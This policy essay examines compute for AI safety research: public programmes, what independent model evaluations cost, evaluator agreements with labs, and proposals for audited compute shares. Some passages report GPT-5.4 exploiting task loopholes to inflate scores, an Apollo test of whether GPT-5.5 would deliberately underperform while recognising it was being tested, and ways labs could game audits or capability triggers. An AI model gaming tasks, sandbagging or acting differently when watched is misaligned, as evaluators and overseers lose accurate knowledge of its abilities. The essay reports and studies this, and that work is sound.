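The table compares these programmes with OpenAI's estimated compute in December 2025. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents using its top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. The public figures are for whole machines, including time used for other sciences.

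| Program | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Empire AI's first machine, 2024 | about 100 | 0.006% |
| NAIRR's federally supported GPUs, January 2026 | about 1,800 | 0.1% |
| UK AI Research Resource, 2025 | about 6,300 | 0.4% |
| EU AI Factories' four largest machines, 2025 | about 37,000 | 2% |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 100% |

At these rates, OpenAI's chips could do in about nine hours what NAIRR's GPUs do in a year. The public machines can still be useful for safety research, but the share of their time it receives limits how much can be done. If safety projects received a tenth of the time on NAIRR's listed GPUs, they would have about 1.6 million H100-hours a year, enough for more than 40 experiments of 37,000 hours each.

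### Machines, donations and orders in a shortage

When chip prices rise, a public program can keep running the machines it already owns. It still pays for electricity and staff, but it doesn't have to buy the chips again. The January 2026 list still included 472 V100s, a model almost nine years old. Researchers with an allocation on one of these systems could keep working through the 2026 shortage, although more people may have joined the queue as commercial clouds became more expensive.

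The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) lost most of its original public capacity when the ageing Summit supercomputer was retired. This happened during the lull in chip demand, so the shortage didn't cause it, but a replacement would have cost much more in 2026 than it would have then.

Donations are less secure, because they cost cloud companies more during a shortage. Lending idle chips to researchers costs a company little more than electricity, but when customers are waiting, it also gives up what they would have paid for that time. The hourly rental price of a B200 more than doubled in early 2026.

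Some donations appear to have been interrupted. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed NVIDIA DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause", while Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park remained available. They gave no reason. The pilot's original two years were just ending, so the companies may simply have reached the end of their commitments. The list also came out before the sharp rise in B200 prices that spring. NVIDIA was again describing its donation as active in June, so the pause doesn't show that it withdrew. Even so, researchers can lose access to donated clouds while the public machines stay available.

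Credits donated in dollars also buy fewer computing hours when prices rise. Microsoft's $20 million pledge carries this risk if its cloud prices rise with the market. Voltage Park promised a set number of hours, so higher prices don't reduce what researchers receive.

Programs that are still buying machines face the same problem with fixed budgets. If all $100 million for NSF's regional hubs went to machines with eight H100s, at the 2024 price of $250,000 per machine, it would buy 3,200 GPUs. If prices rose by half, it would buy about 2,130. Suppliers may also serve larger customers first, though this is inferred from the 2023 shortage, when small buyers struggled to get GPUs, rather than from a documented delay to a NAIRR order.

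Governments can also quickly change which research gets priority on public computers. In March 2020, the US government and its partners offered time on federal supercomputers, including Summit, for COVID-19 research. Officials could likewise put AI for defense or drug discovery ahead of safety research if they decided it was more urgent.

Expansion plans are even easier to change, since nobody is using the machines yet. In August 2024, Britain's new government dropped £1.3 billion of planned computing projects, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource, saying its predecessor had not funded them. The following year, it restored a supercomputer planned for Edinburgh. The government made the 2024 cuts for budget reasons, at a time when chips were becoming easier to get.

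In the United States, the administration's 2027 proposals would give $1.2 billion to AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge while cutting NSF's budget by 55 percent, according to R&D World. Both sites are Department of Energy laboratories, and one supplied most of NAIRR's capacity in 2024. Academic safety researchers could benefit if the department again offers a large share of a new machine through NAIRR, but the added computing might not help them if the department keeps it for its own scientific missions.

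### Would industry do the work anyway?

One objection to public compute is that taxpayers may pay for research that companies would have done themselves. NAIRR's published examples include an AI system that identifies agricultural pests and another that plans cancer treatment, both of which could become commercial products. NSF also wants the next phase of NAIRR to include startups and small businesses, which strengthens the objection. Donors such as NVIDIA and Microsoft benefit too, because students who learn on their systems may later become customers.

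NSF replies that NAIRR supports early, high-risk research long before it is commercially viable, and that many teams would have found their work difficult or impossible without the program. NSF has an interest in saying so, and it has not published a comparison with similar researchers whose applications failed. Such a comparison would be possible because the pilot could not support some projects that reviewers had rated positively.

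Even when a company would do similar research, it might not publish the results. NAIRR requires openness, so other researchers can check and build on what its users find. This matters particularly for safety, because a company has good reason to look for weaknesses in its own coding assistant but, unlike the Louisiana team, has a product to protect and so has less reason to publish an attack that works on it.

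The reply is therefore stronger for safety research and independent testing than for applications that companies could sell. But a programme that doesn't reserve computing time for safety research or testing will support it only when researchers propose it and reviewers choose it over other proposals.

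## Independent evaluators and the cost of testing frontier models

Unlike university researchers, who mostly need chips, independent evaluators mostly need inference on the labs' own models. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. When it tests Claude, the model runs on computers that Anthropic owns or rents, and METR's software sends it instructions over the internet. METR itself needs little more than ordinary servers to host the simulated computer the agent works on.

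Some tests require the evaluator to have GPUs. METR's RE-Bench gives an agent seven machine-learning research problems and up to eight hours on one to six H100s for each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one pass through the suite at 56 to 336 H100-hours. That would cost about $90 to $540 at $1.60 per GPU-hour, a typical price for older chips in November 2026. Interpretability work on a large open-weight model costs more. Holding a model with 600 billion parameters takes about 16 A100s, which would cost roughly $18,000 a month at the same price.

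### One evaluation, step by step

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is judged by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

The evaluators first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. Next they choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it, and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. Then they run the real test, which has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time, making about 1,000 attempts in total. Afterwards the staff check whether the agent had enough tokens and whether it cheated, and several people review the suspicious attempts.

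The computing bill for such a test is a product of four numbers:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public accounts of testing costs. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts produced logs of about 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000. The average attempt used about 115,000 tokens and cost about $1.84, or $16 per million tokens.

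That average covers models with very different prices. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents and 40 cents. The scaffold also affects cost and accuracy. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5 percent right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6 percent.

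At the leaderboard's average cost per attempt, METR's 1,000 attempts would cost $1,840. The actual cost is probably much higher, because METR uses longer tasks and focuses on the strongest models. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its costs and was told they are hard to state. METR wants to measure the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost, so it keeps an agent running until more computing stops improving the results.

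### Why longer tasks cost so much more

At each step, an agent reads what has happened so far, chooses an action, and receives the result. In a simple scaffold, the model processes the entire history again every time, and the evaluator pays for all of it.

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 300. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on, so over n steps it reads 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. The table uses Opus 4.1's prices. The last column assumes that the lab charges a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already read, since labs can store and reuse some of the earlier processing.

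| Steps per attempt | Tokens read per attempt | Cost of 1,000 attempts | Cost with cheaper rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210,000 | $3,600 | $1,000 |
| 50 | 1.3 million | $20,000 | $3,700 |
| 200 | 20.1 million | $306,000 | $37,000 |

Ten times as many steps cost 85 times as much at full price and 36 times as much with the discount. A scaffold can limit this growth by replacing old history with a summary, a method called compaction. The bill then rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

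Evaluators also get different results when they spend more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models tried to hack into a simulated network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. At a flat price of $15 per million tokens, this increase would raise the cost of one attempt from $150 to $1,500. Six attempts at each of ten such tasks would then cost $90,000.

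Repeated attempts matter particularly when testing for dangerous abilities, because a hacker needs to succeed only once. If a model can break into a network in one attempt out of ten, a test with a single attempt will miss that ability 90 percent of the time. A test with six attempts will miss it 53 percent of the time, and only with 22 attempts does the chance of missing it fall below 10 percent. Measuring reliability also requires repeated runs. On one customer-service benchmark, agents that succeeded 60 percent of the time in a single run succeeded in all of eight runs only 25 percent of the time. Running the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

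For older benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed list of questions, researchers can cut the computing 100- to 200-fold and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best comparable saving is 2- to 3.5-fold. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves tokens by predicting from an agent's early steps whether it will succeed. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800, so many tests are already affordable. The cheaper methods are designed to preserve rankings, which suits routine comparisons, but someone testing whether a model can break into a network needs to know what it can do rather than how it ranks.

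METR will need longer tasks in any case. Human contractors took eight hours or less on most of the tasks behind its original time horizon, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said that even an expanded set was nearly too easy for the best models by February. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. New tasks take staff time as well as tokens, because METR usually pays people to attempt them to learn how long they take. RE-Bench alone required 71 attempts by human experts.

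### Who pays

Nonprofit evaluators rely largely on grants and donations. The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, which has also been promised priority access to public research computers. Academics use research grants, and some get API credits from an AI lab.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that money now limits academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists before technical ability does. The prices support this for academics. One evaluation on PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. OpenAI, which created the benchmark, also built a version that skips running the code because many groups could not afford the full one. The argument is weaker for government institutes. The article names none that dropped a test for lack of money, and it describes the British institute running agents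 for millions of steps.

Labs often cover part of the cost of having their models tested. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarized OpenAI's policy, OpenAI gives outside assessors either funding or subsidized compute and does not tie payment to favorable results. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement in which Anthropic supplied access to the model.

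In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of testing. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and it did not say how much of the investment would pay for compute.

Evaluators also pay to run the same tests more than once. A lab, a university group and an auditor may all run the same model through the same benchmark and each publish a single score. If they shared the full records of their runs, the next group could spend its budget on a new test. Sharing would help most with public benchmarks, since evaluators keep some tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

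### Depending on the company being tested

Besides setting the price, a lab sets rate limits, which cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute and can restrict how much testing fits into the time available. With 200 steps per attempt, the 1,000 attempts in the table would need 20.1 billion tokens. That would take a week at a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, or two weeks at 1 million, even if the software ran day and night without failing.

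METR says that its time-horizon test should in theory take about a day to run but usually takes at least one to two weeks, because software fails, tasks need fixing and people have to check the results. An evaluator may not have two weeks before a release. A low rate limit could slow the test enough to use up all the time set aside for those repairs and checks. During a shortage, the lab has a reason to keep limits low, because paying customers want the same inference capacity.

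API credits add another risk. A nonprofit can spend a grant on any company's model, but it can spend Anthropic's credits only with Anthropic, and only for as long as Anthropic honors them. If Anthropic ends the arrangement, the nonprofit can still buy access to released models at the normal price, but not to unreleased ones.

Gyges (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has there. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An evaluator who knows that next year's access depends on the lab's goodwill may soften a finding even if the lab never withdraws anything. Gyges' argument is based on METR's position, however, rather than on any report that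 METR changed.

### Tests that ran short

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, but it has sometimes given testers little time. In February 2025, METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model. A week is the low end of the range METR now gives for a single time-horizon measurement, and it left almost no time to investigate a surprising result.

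METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including the model's visible reasoning. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). This included the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR called the assessment preliminary. Outside tests can catch mistakes in a company's own results, but METR could do little of that because most of its evidence came from Anthropic.

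Staff shortages limit which models METR tests, and METR says its limited capacity may lead it to skip some releases. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paused its tests of new models to work on making the results more reliable, which requires many more runs.

The British institute's hacking test is the clearest case in which the computing budget limited the result. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the score showed what the models could do with that budget, not the most they could do. OpenAI recommends in its playbook that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound. A reader who mistook it for an upper limit could wrongly conclude that a model was too weak to be dangerous.

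Evaluators still face some limits even with more generous access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see the models' unedited reasoning during a one-month window. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

METR's next detailed look at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could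 not judge whether METR had chosen the right one.

In these accounts, labs limited the time and information they gave evaluators, and evaluators ran short of staff and, in the hacking test, of tokens. None of the accounts describes a lab cutting off an evaluator's credits partway through a test.

### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had begun work on those terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six team members company equipment and a place to work, and lets them use internal tools. Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

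Anthropic does not appear to have guaranteed METR any amount of compute. Giving METR the same access as an employee would not guarantee it either, since OpenAI's managers turned down requests for chips from the company's own Superalignment team.

In September, Altman had also promised employee-level access. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behavior, said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

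The four agreements treat compute differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work of Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Transluce published the terms of its own agreement.

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | What the published terms say about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI provides the "compute needed" for independent testing in the first stage |
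| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR works within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI covers the cost of compute |
| Goodfire | Models' internal computations during training | No commitment in the description Mowshowitz quotes |

OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce the compute "needed" without saying who judges the need, and it does not commit to a number of chip-hours, a rate limit or a place in the queue. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI will pay for compute during a six-week pilot beginning in early December and will decide on any request for further access. If chips were short, OpenAI could make the evaluators wait without breaking these terms.

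The agreements do let evaluators publicly disclose limits on their work, a protection that the Superalignment team lacked. Transluce will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes four months of work by a team of six, says OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI gave Apollo too little compute for a planned test, Apollo could say so in its report.

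Paying for an evaluator's compute also creates a conflict that these agreements have not resolved. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI will pay for the compute used in every experiment Transluce runs there. Evaluators of an unreleased model may have to use the lab's compute, since a lab is unlikely to let them copy the model to someone else's chips. An outside funder could pay for that compute, but the lab would still decide when the evaluator's jobs ran.

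### Is compute what limits evaluators?

Apollo Research thinks the bigger problem is what evaluators can examine and when. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the lab might have been using the model internally for months. Much of the danger also depends on the lab's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by sending questions to a model. Apollo points out that testing the final version could not have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved models still in development.

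More computing would not have solved these problems, or another that Apollo met when it tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 percent of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it recognized a possible alignment test. Running the test ten times as often would measure more precisely how the model behaves when it recognizes a possible test, but would not show how it behaves otherwise.

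Skilled people are scarce too. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six after reviewers discounted successes in which the model had exploited loopholes in the tasks. Without those reviewers, even unlimited tokens would have left the estimate more than twice as high. If METR's whole process takes one or two weeks and the attempts take one day of it, doubling the speed of inference would save only about half a day. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, cited by EconoTimes, has also argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

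Access, information and staff probably limited METR and Apollo more than compute did in 2026. The evidence comes mostly from evaluators that labs already work with. A university group that pays list prices for a released model has all the access it needs for many tests, so its budget can be the tighter limit. Even a well-funded government institute used up its token budget before the models stopped improving.

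The balance is also likely to shift as labs give evaluators more access, because there will be more to test. An evaluator who follows a training run can test many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, instead of only the final model. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, and researchers who studied them noted that testing every checkpoint could cost more than the original training.

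METR's agreement with OpenAI includes checkpoints from its largest reinforcement learning run. Running 1,000 attempts of 200 steps on each of 30 checkpoints would cost METR between $1.1 million and $9.2 million at the prices in the table. METR could spend less by testing most checkpoints on only a few tasks, but it might then miss when a model's behavior changed. Few nonprofits could pay the full amount, while Anthropic spends $9.2 million on compute in about two hours. Evaluators who gain this kind of access will therefore rely on the labs for compute more than they did when they tested only finished models.

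## Proposals to reserve a share of compute for safety

In 2024, the year after OpenAI's promise, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. That is far above the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic later reported, but a budget also pays for staff and data. For example, a lab with a $100 million research budget might spend $60 million of it on compute. If safety received $3 million of that compute and $30 million of the remaining $40 million, it would get about a third of the budget but only 5 percent of the research compute.

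In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. According to Gan, the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

### A minimum share with published results

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The group wants the US government to be able to slow, or "pace", the most advanced AI work. It proposed a law requiring frontier labs to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

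A lab could also count compute donated to outside safety nonprofits toward the reserved share, which could matter a great deal to researchers outside the labs. One percent of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 was about 17,400 H100-equivalents, nearly ten times the combined compute of the federally supported GPUs on NAIRR's list.

A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects are both and the lab knows far more about them. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring labs to publish the results of research done with the reserved compute and, with some exceptions, the code. A lab that used the compute for capability research would then be paying for work that its competitors could also use. But a lab that has to publish might keep its best models and methods out of the experiments, which would make the safety research less useful.

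The AI Futures Project proposes starting with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm even if labs spent all of it on capability research. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the work improved safety without improving capability much. They could then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent.

### Audited disclosure, step by step

Requiring labs to reserve a minimum share of compute for safety is of little use if nobody can check it. Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that labs should first publish how they use their compute and let outside auditors verify it. The auditors would have to check that the chips they can see are doing what the lab says, and that the lab isn't using others they can't see.

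A week later, Larsen and Dean described how this could work. First, the lab logs every job. For a research job, the log records its owner, the chips it used and for how long, its code and data, the AI agent that started it and any other jobs it started in turn. For inference, the log records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether any of the data goes back into training. Anthropic would have to change its accounting to do this, because it says in its registration statement, which Gan quotes, that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

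Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The lab then converts hours on different chips to a single unit, such as H100-hours. Otherwise, it could overstate how much compute its safety researchers get by giving them old chips, like those the Superalignment team reportedly got. The lab also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare machines and new ones not yet in use.

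The lab publishes the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of its error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capability research. Larsen and Dean would start by adding the disclosure to the safety framework that labs publish under California's SB 53. They would then move it somewhere with heavier penalties for false statements, such as the company's financial reports. They expect that executives who had to answer for the figures would check them more carefully themselves.

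An outside auditor then verifies the disclosure. With reliable figures, a government or the lab itself could cap the share of compute that goes to capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

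### Where the freed compute would go

Larsen and Dean give hypothetical figures for how a lab might split its compute before and after such a shift.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first column adds up to 98 percent. The other 2 percent is apparently customer use that feeds back into training. Larsen and Dean add such use to capability research, for a total of 66 percent. The capability total in the second column is 20 percent.

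Compute for other research nearly triples, but so does compute for customers and safeguards, because the example seems to spread the freed compute in proportion to what each use already had. Capability research's share of the lab's compute falls by 45 percentage points. About 32 of those points go to customers and about 7 go to other research.

A cap alone would not guarantee even those 7 points. A lab could comply by giving all the freed compute to paying customers, leaving none of it for safety researchers. "Other research" also isn't limited to safety, and Westover and Sheffield's definition could include some product development. To protect safety research, a government would have to combine the cap with a minimum like the one the AI Futures Project proposed in August.

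### Relabeled jobs and hidden chips

Larsen and Dean count a job as capability research if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield, who also favor a strict rule, want a definition that meets three tests: limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, this should hold even when labs reframe their projects to get around the definition, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Westover and Sheffield would not worry much about jobs that use very little compute.

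A strict definition could hurt some safety researchers, though. Mixed projects, such as training a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, would have to compete with the next frontier model for a much smaller pool of compute.

Larsen and Dean also list ways a lab could get around the audit. It could run capability research on outside compute that the audit doesn't cover, label capability research as something else, or report false figures. Executives might deceive the auditors, or staff might hide work from the executives. Larsen and Dean worry particularly about outside compute and mislabeled work, because both can happen without anyone intending to lie.

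They conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if labs tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of a lab's total compute, an auditor could easily tell a lab that uses 66 percent of its compute for capability research from one that uses 20 percent, but could not tell whether a lab uses 5 percent for safety research or none.

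The random sample of projects would help catch mislabeled work. Suppose 2 percent of the compute outside the capability category actually went to capability research. Larsen and Dean propose sampling projects in proportion to their compute, so a sample of 30 would have about a 45 percent chance of including some of this work. After four disclosures, the chance would be about 91 percent, but readers would still have to recognize the work from the lab's own description.

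In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that limits on compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but calls them "fairly easy to game". Leicht would combine them with safety standards that labs must meet before going further and direct limits on how fast AI may improve.

A treaty between rival countries would need stronger proof of compliance than a domestic rule. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026) says the technical tools for providing that proof are not ready to use. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside the companies would probably be enough to enforce rules within the United States.

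### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Gan uses a mathematical model of a single lab to compare taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can do all of the lab's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Gan assumes that capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. In the model, total compute doubles every six months.

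In the model, halving the share for capability research delays the end of the period by only about four months, because research has diminishing returns and total compute keeps growing. Safety research has diminishing returns too. Half of what the lab learns about safety takes no dedicated compute, such as what it learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

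If the compute reserved for safety comes from customers' share, they get less service during the takeoff period, but better models still arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their compute and safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the end of the period, when the lab no longer needs compute for capability research and can use it to serve them.

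The less harmful choice for customers therefore depends on how much of that freed compute they could use. In Gan's baseline, the threshold is 63.5 percent of the lab's total compute. If customers could use more than that after the takeoff period, they would lose a lot from a delay, and the extra safety compute should come from their share. If they could use less, some of it should come from capability research as well. Customers would end up with 95 percent if the lab could switch all its research chips to serving them, but would stay at 45 percent if it could switch none.

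Gan's answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute. Taking a percentage point from a share that large slows research less, so research becomes the better source of safety compute no matter how much customers could use later. Because at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, Gan concludes that the company's extra safety compute should come from capability research. But Gan acknowledges that capability research alone could account for less than 64 percent.

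Each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last, so a large enough increase in compute for safety research should come partly from capability research, even if customers could later use all the chips.

### How Gan gets from 75 percent to 51

Gan limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If customers give up compute at a constant rate, safety's share of compute can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent. The probability of a permanent loss of human control over AI then falls from 75 to 58 percent.

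The probability falls to 51 percent if the lab does most of the extra safety research early. A simpler version, which gives safety 25.8 percent of compute for about the first 12 months and 5 percent after that, lowers it to 52 percent. Early research protects against all the danger that follows. It also takes less service away from customers, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with at that stage.

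Gan calculates the probability of catastrophe P as

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the danger added up over the whole takeoff period. The early safety research cuts H almost in half, from 1.39 to 0.71. Starting from a 25 percent probability, it cuts H from 0.29 to 0.15, and the probability falls to 14 percent. Both results are therefore the same proportional cut in danger, applied to different starting guesses.

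The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's August proposal, which offered it "for the sake of example". Gan's estimate of the benefit of safety research comes from the same example, in which strict safety rules lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and works out how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. On that estimate, one more year of safety research at 5 percent of compute would remove about 64 percent of all later danger. Nobody has measured anything like this, so the fall to 51 percent is not evidence that safety research works that well.

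Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because a highly capable AI that is still under control could help align its successors. In a version where the danger continues, taking compute from customers at a constant rate, with the same limit on their losses, leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

Whether the extra compute should come from customers or capability research depends heavily on how Gan values service to customers. If the value of extra service declined faster than Gan assumes, capability research should contribute even if customers could later use all the chips. If it declined more slowly, customers should give up all the extra compute even if they could later use none of the chips.

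### 25 percent at a set level of capability

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's overall ability. That is well above the 169 that GPT-6 Astra scored. The share would keep rising beyond 25 percent after models reach 205.

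The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where ptd says safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The choice of 205 seems to come from comparing the worst nuclear disaster, which ptd estimates caused $700 billion of damage, with the worst AI attack so far, which it estimates caused $3 billion to $6 billion. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index, so the rise from 169 to 205, a little over seven doublings, would make the danger about 147 times as great. A similar attack would then cause between $440 billion and $880 billion of damage.

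ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. The comparison with nuclear power is also weak, because the cost of making a reactor safe says little about how much compute alignment research needs.

A bigger problem is that the 25 percent commitment could take effect too late. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI outperforms top experts at about 210 points, so the commitment could start just before AI reaches that level. In Gan's model, that is near the end of the takeoff period, when extra safety research can prevent little of the danger. ptd also calls the proposal "obviously, not enough" but thinks labs might agree to it and that it would set a useful precedent.

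The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a similar "if-then" approach. If automated AI research crossed a set risk threshold, policy would encourage companies to move compute and talent out of the dangerous work.

### Three ways to write the commitment

A lab could reserve a percentage of its compute for safety, a fixed amount, or a share that rises with capability. The table compares these options for a lab that has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its compute every year, the same growth as in the earlier example of OpenAI's promise. In the last column, the lab reaches the set capability level at the start of the fourth year.

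| Year | Total compute | 5% of all compute | Fixed 20 units a year | 5%, then 25% at a set capability level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 300 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 900 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 135 | 20 | 675 |

The amount of compute OpenAI promised did not grow with the company, as a percentage of all its compute would have. A lab that commits to a percentage also needs to set a short period for meeting it. If the period is a year, the lab could give its safety researchers almost nothing for eleven months and make up the difference in the last month.

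OpenAI's promise was closer to a fixed amount, but OpenAI published no quantity or schedule. Promising a specific number of H100-hours every quarter would have let the team show a shortfall after three months and made long experiments easier to plan. However, a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the lab's total compute as the lab grows.

A share tied to capability provides the most compute when the models are most dangerous. However, it could leave most of the compute to the last year, as a back-loaded promise does. In the table, 91 percent of the safety compute arrives in the fourth year. A lab would also have a reason to make its models do badly on the tests that trigger the increase, or to keep its strongest model unreleased and untested. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors see test results for internal models and look for signs that a company trained them to underperform.

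A lab could combine these designs by reserving a small percentage of all compute at first, as the AI Futures Project suggests, and raising it at several capability levels instead of one. If Gan is right about the value of early research, the largest increase should come near the start of the takeoff period.

None of the three designs defines which work counts as safety work. OpenAI later wrote that its 20 percent had always been for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and that it was keeping the commitment. Outsiders couldn't check this because the promise was worded so loosely. A better promise would list the eligible work, name the teams or outside groups entitled to the compute, and specify who settles disputes. It would also bind the managers who set the quarterly budgets, and an auditor would report whether they complied.

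### When safety research also improves capability

Even genuine safety research can make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25 percent of compute on safety would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent directly on capability research. Under its proposed minimums, capability research gets only 5 percent, so this side effect would double the effective compute for improving capability.

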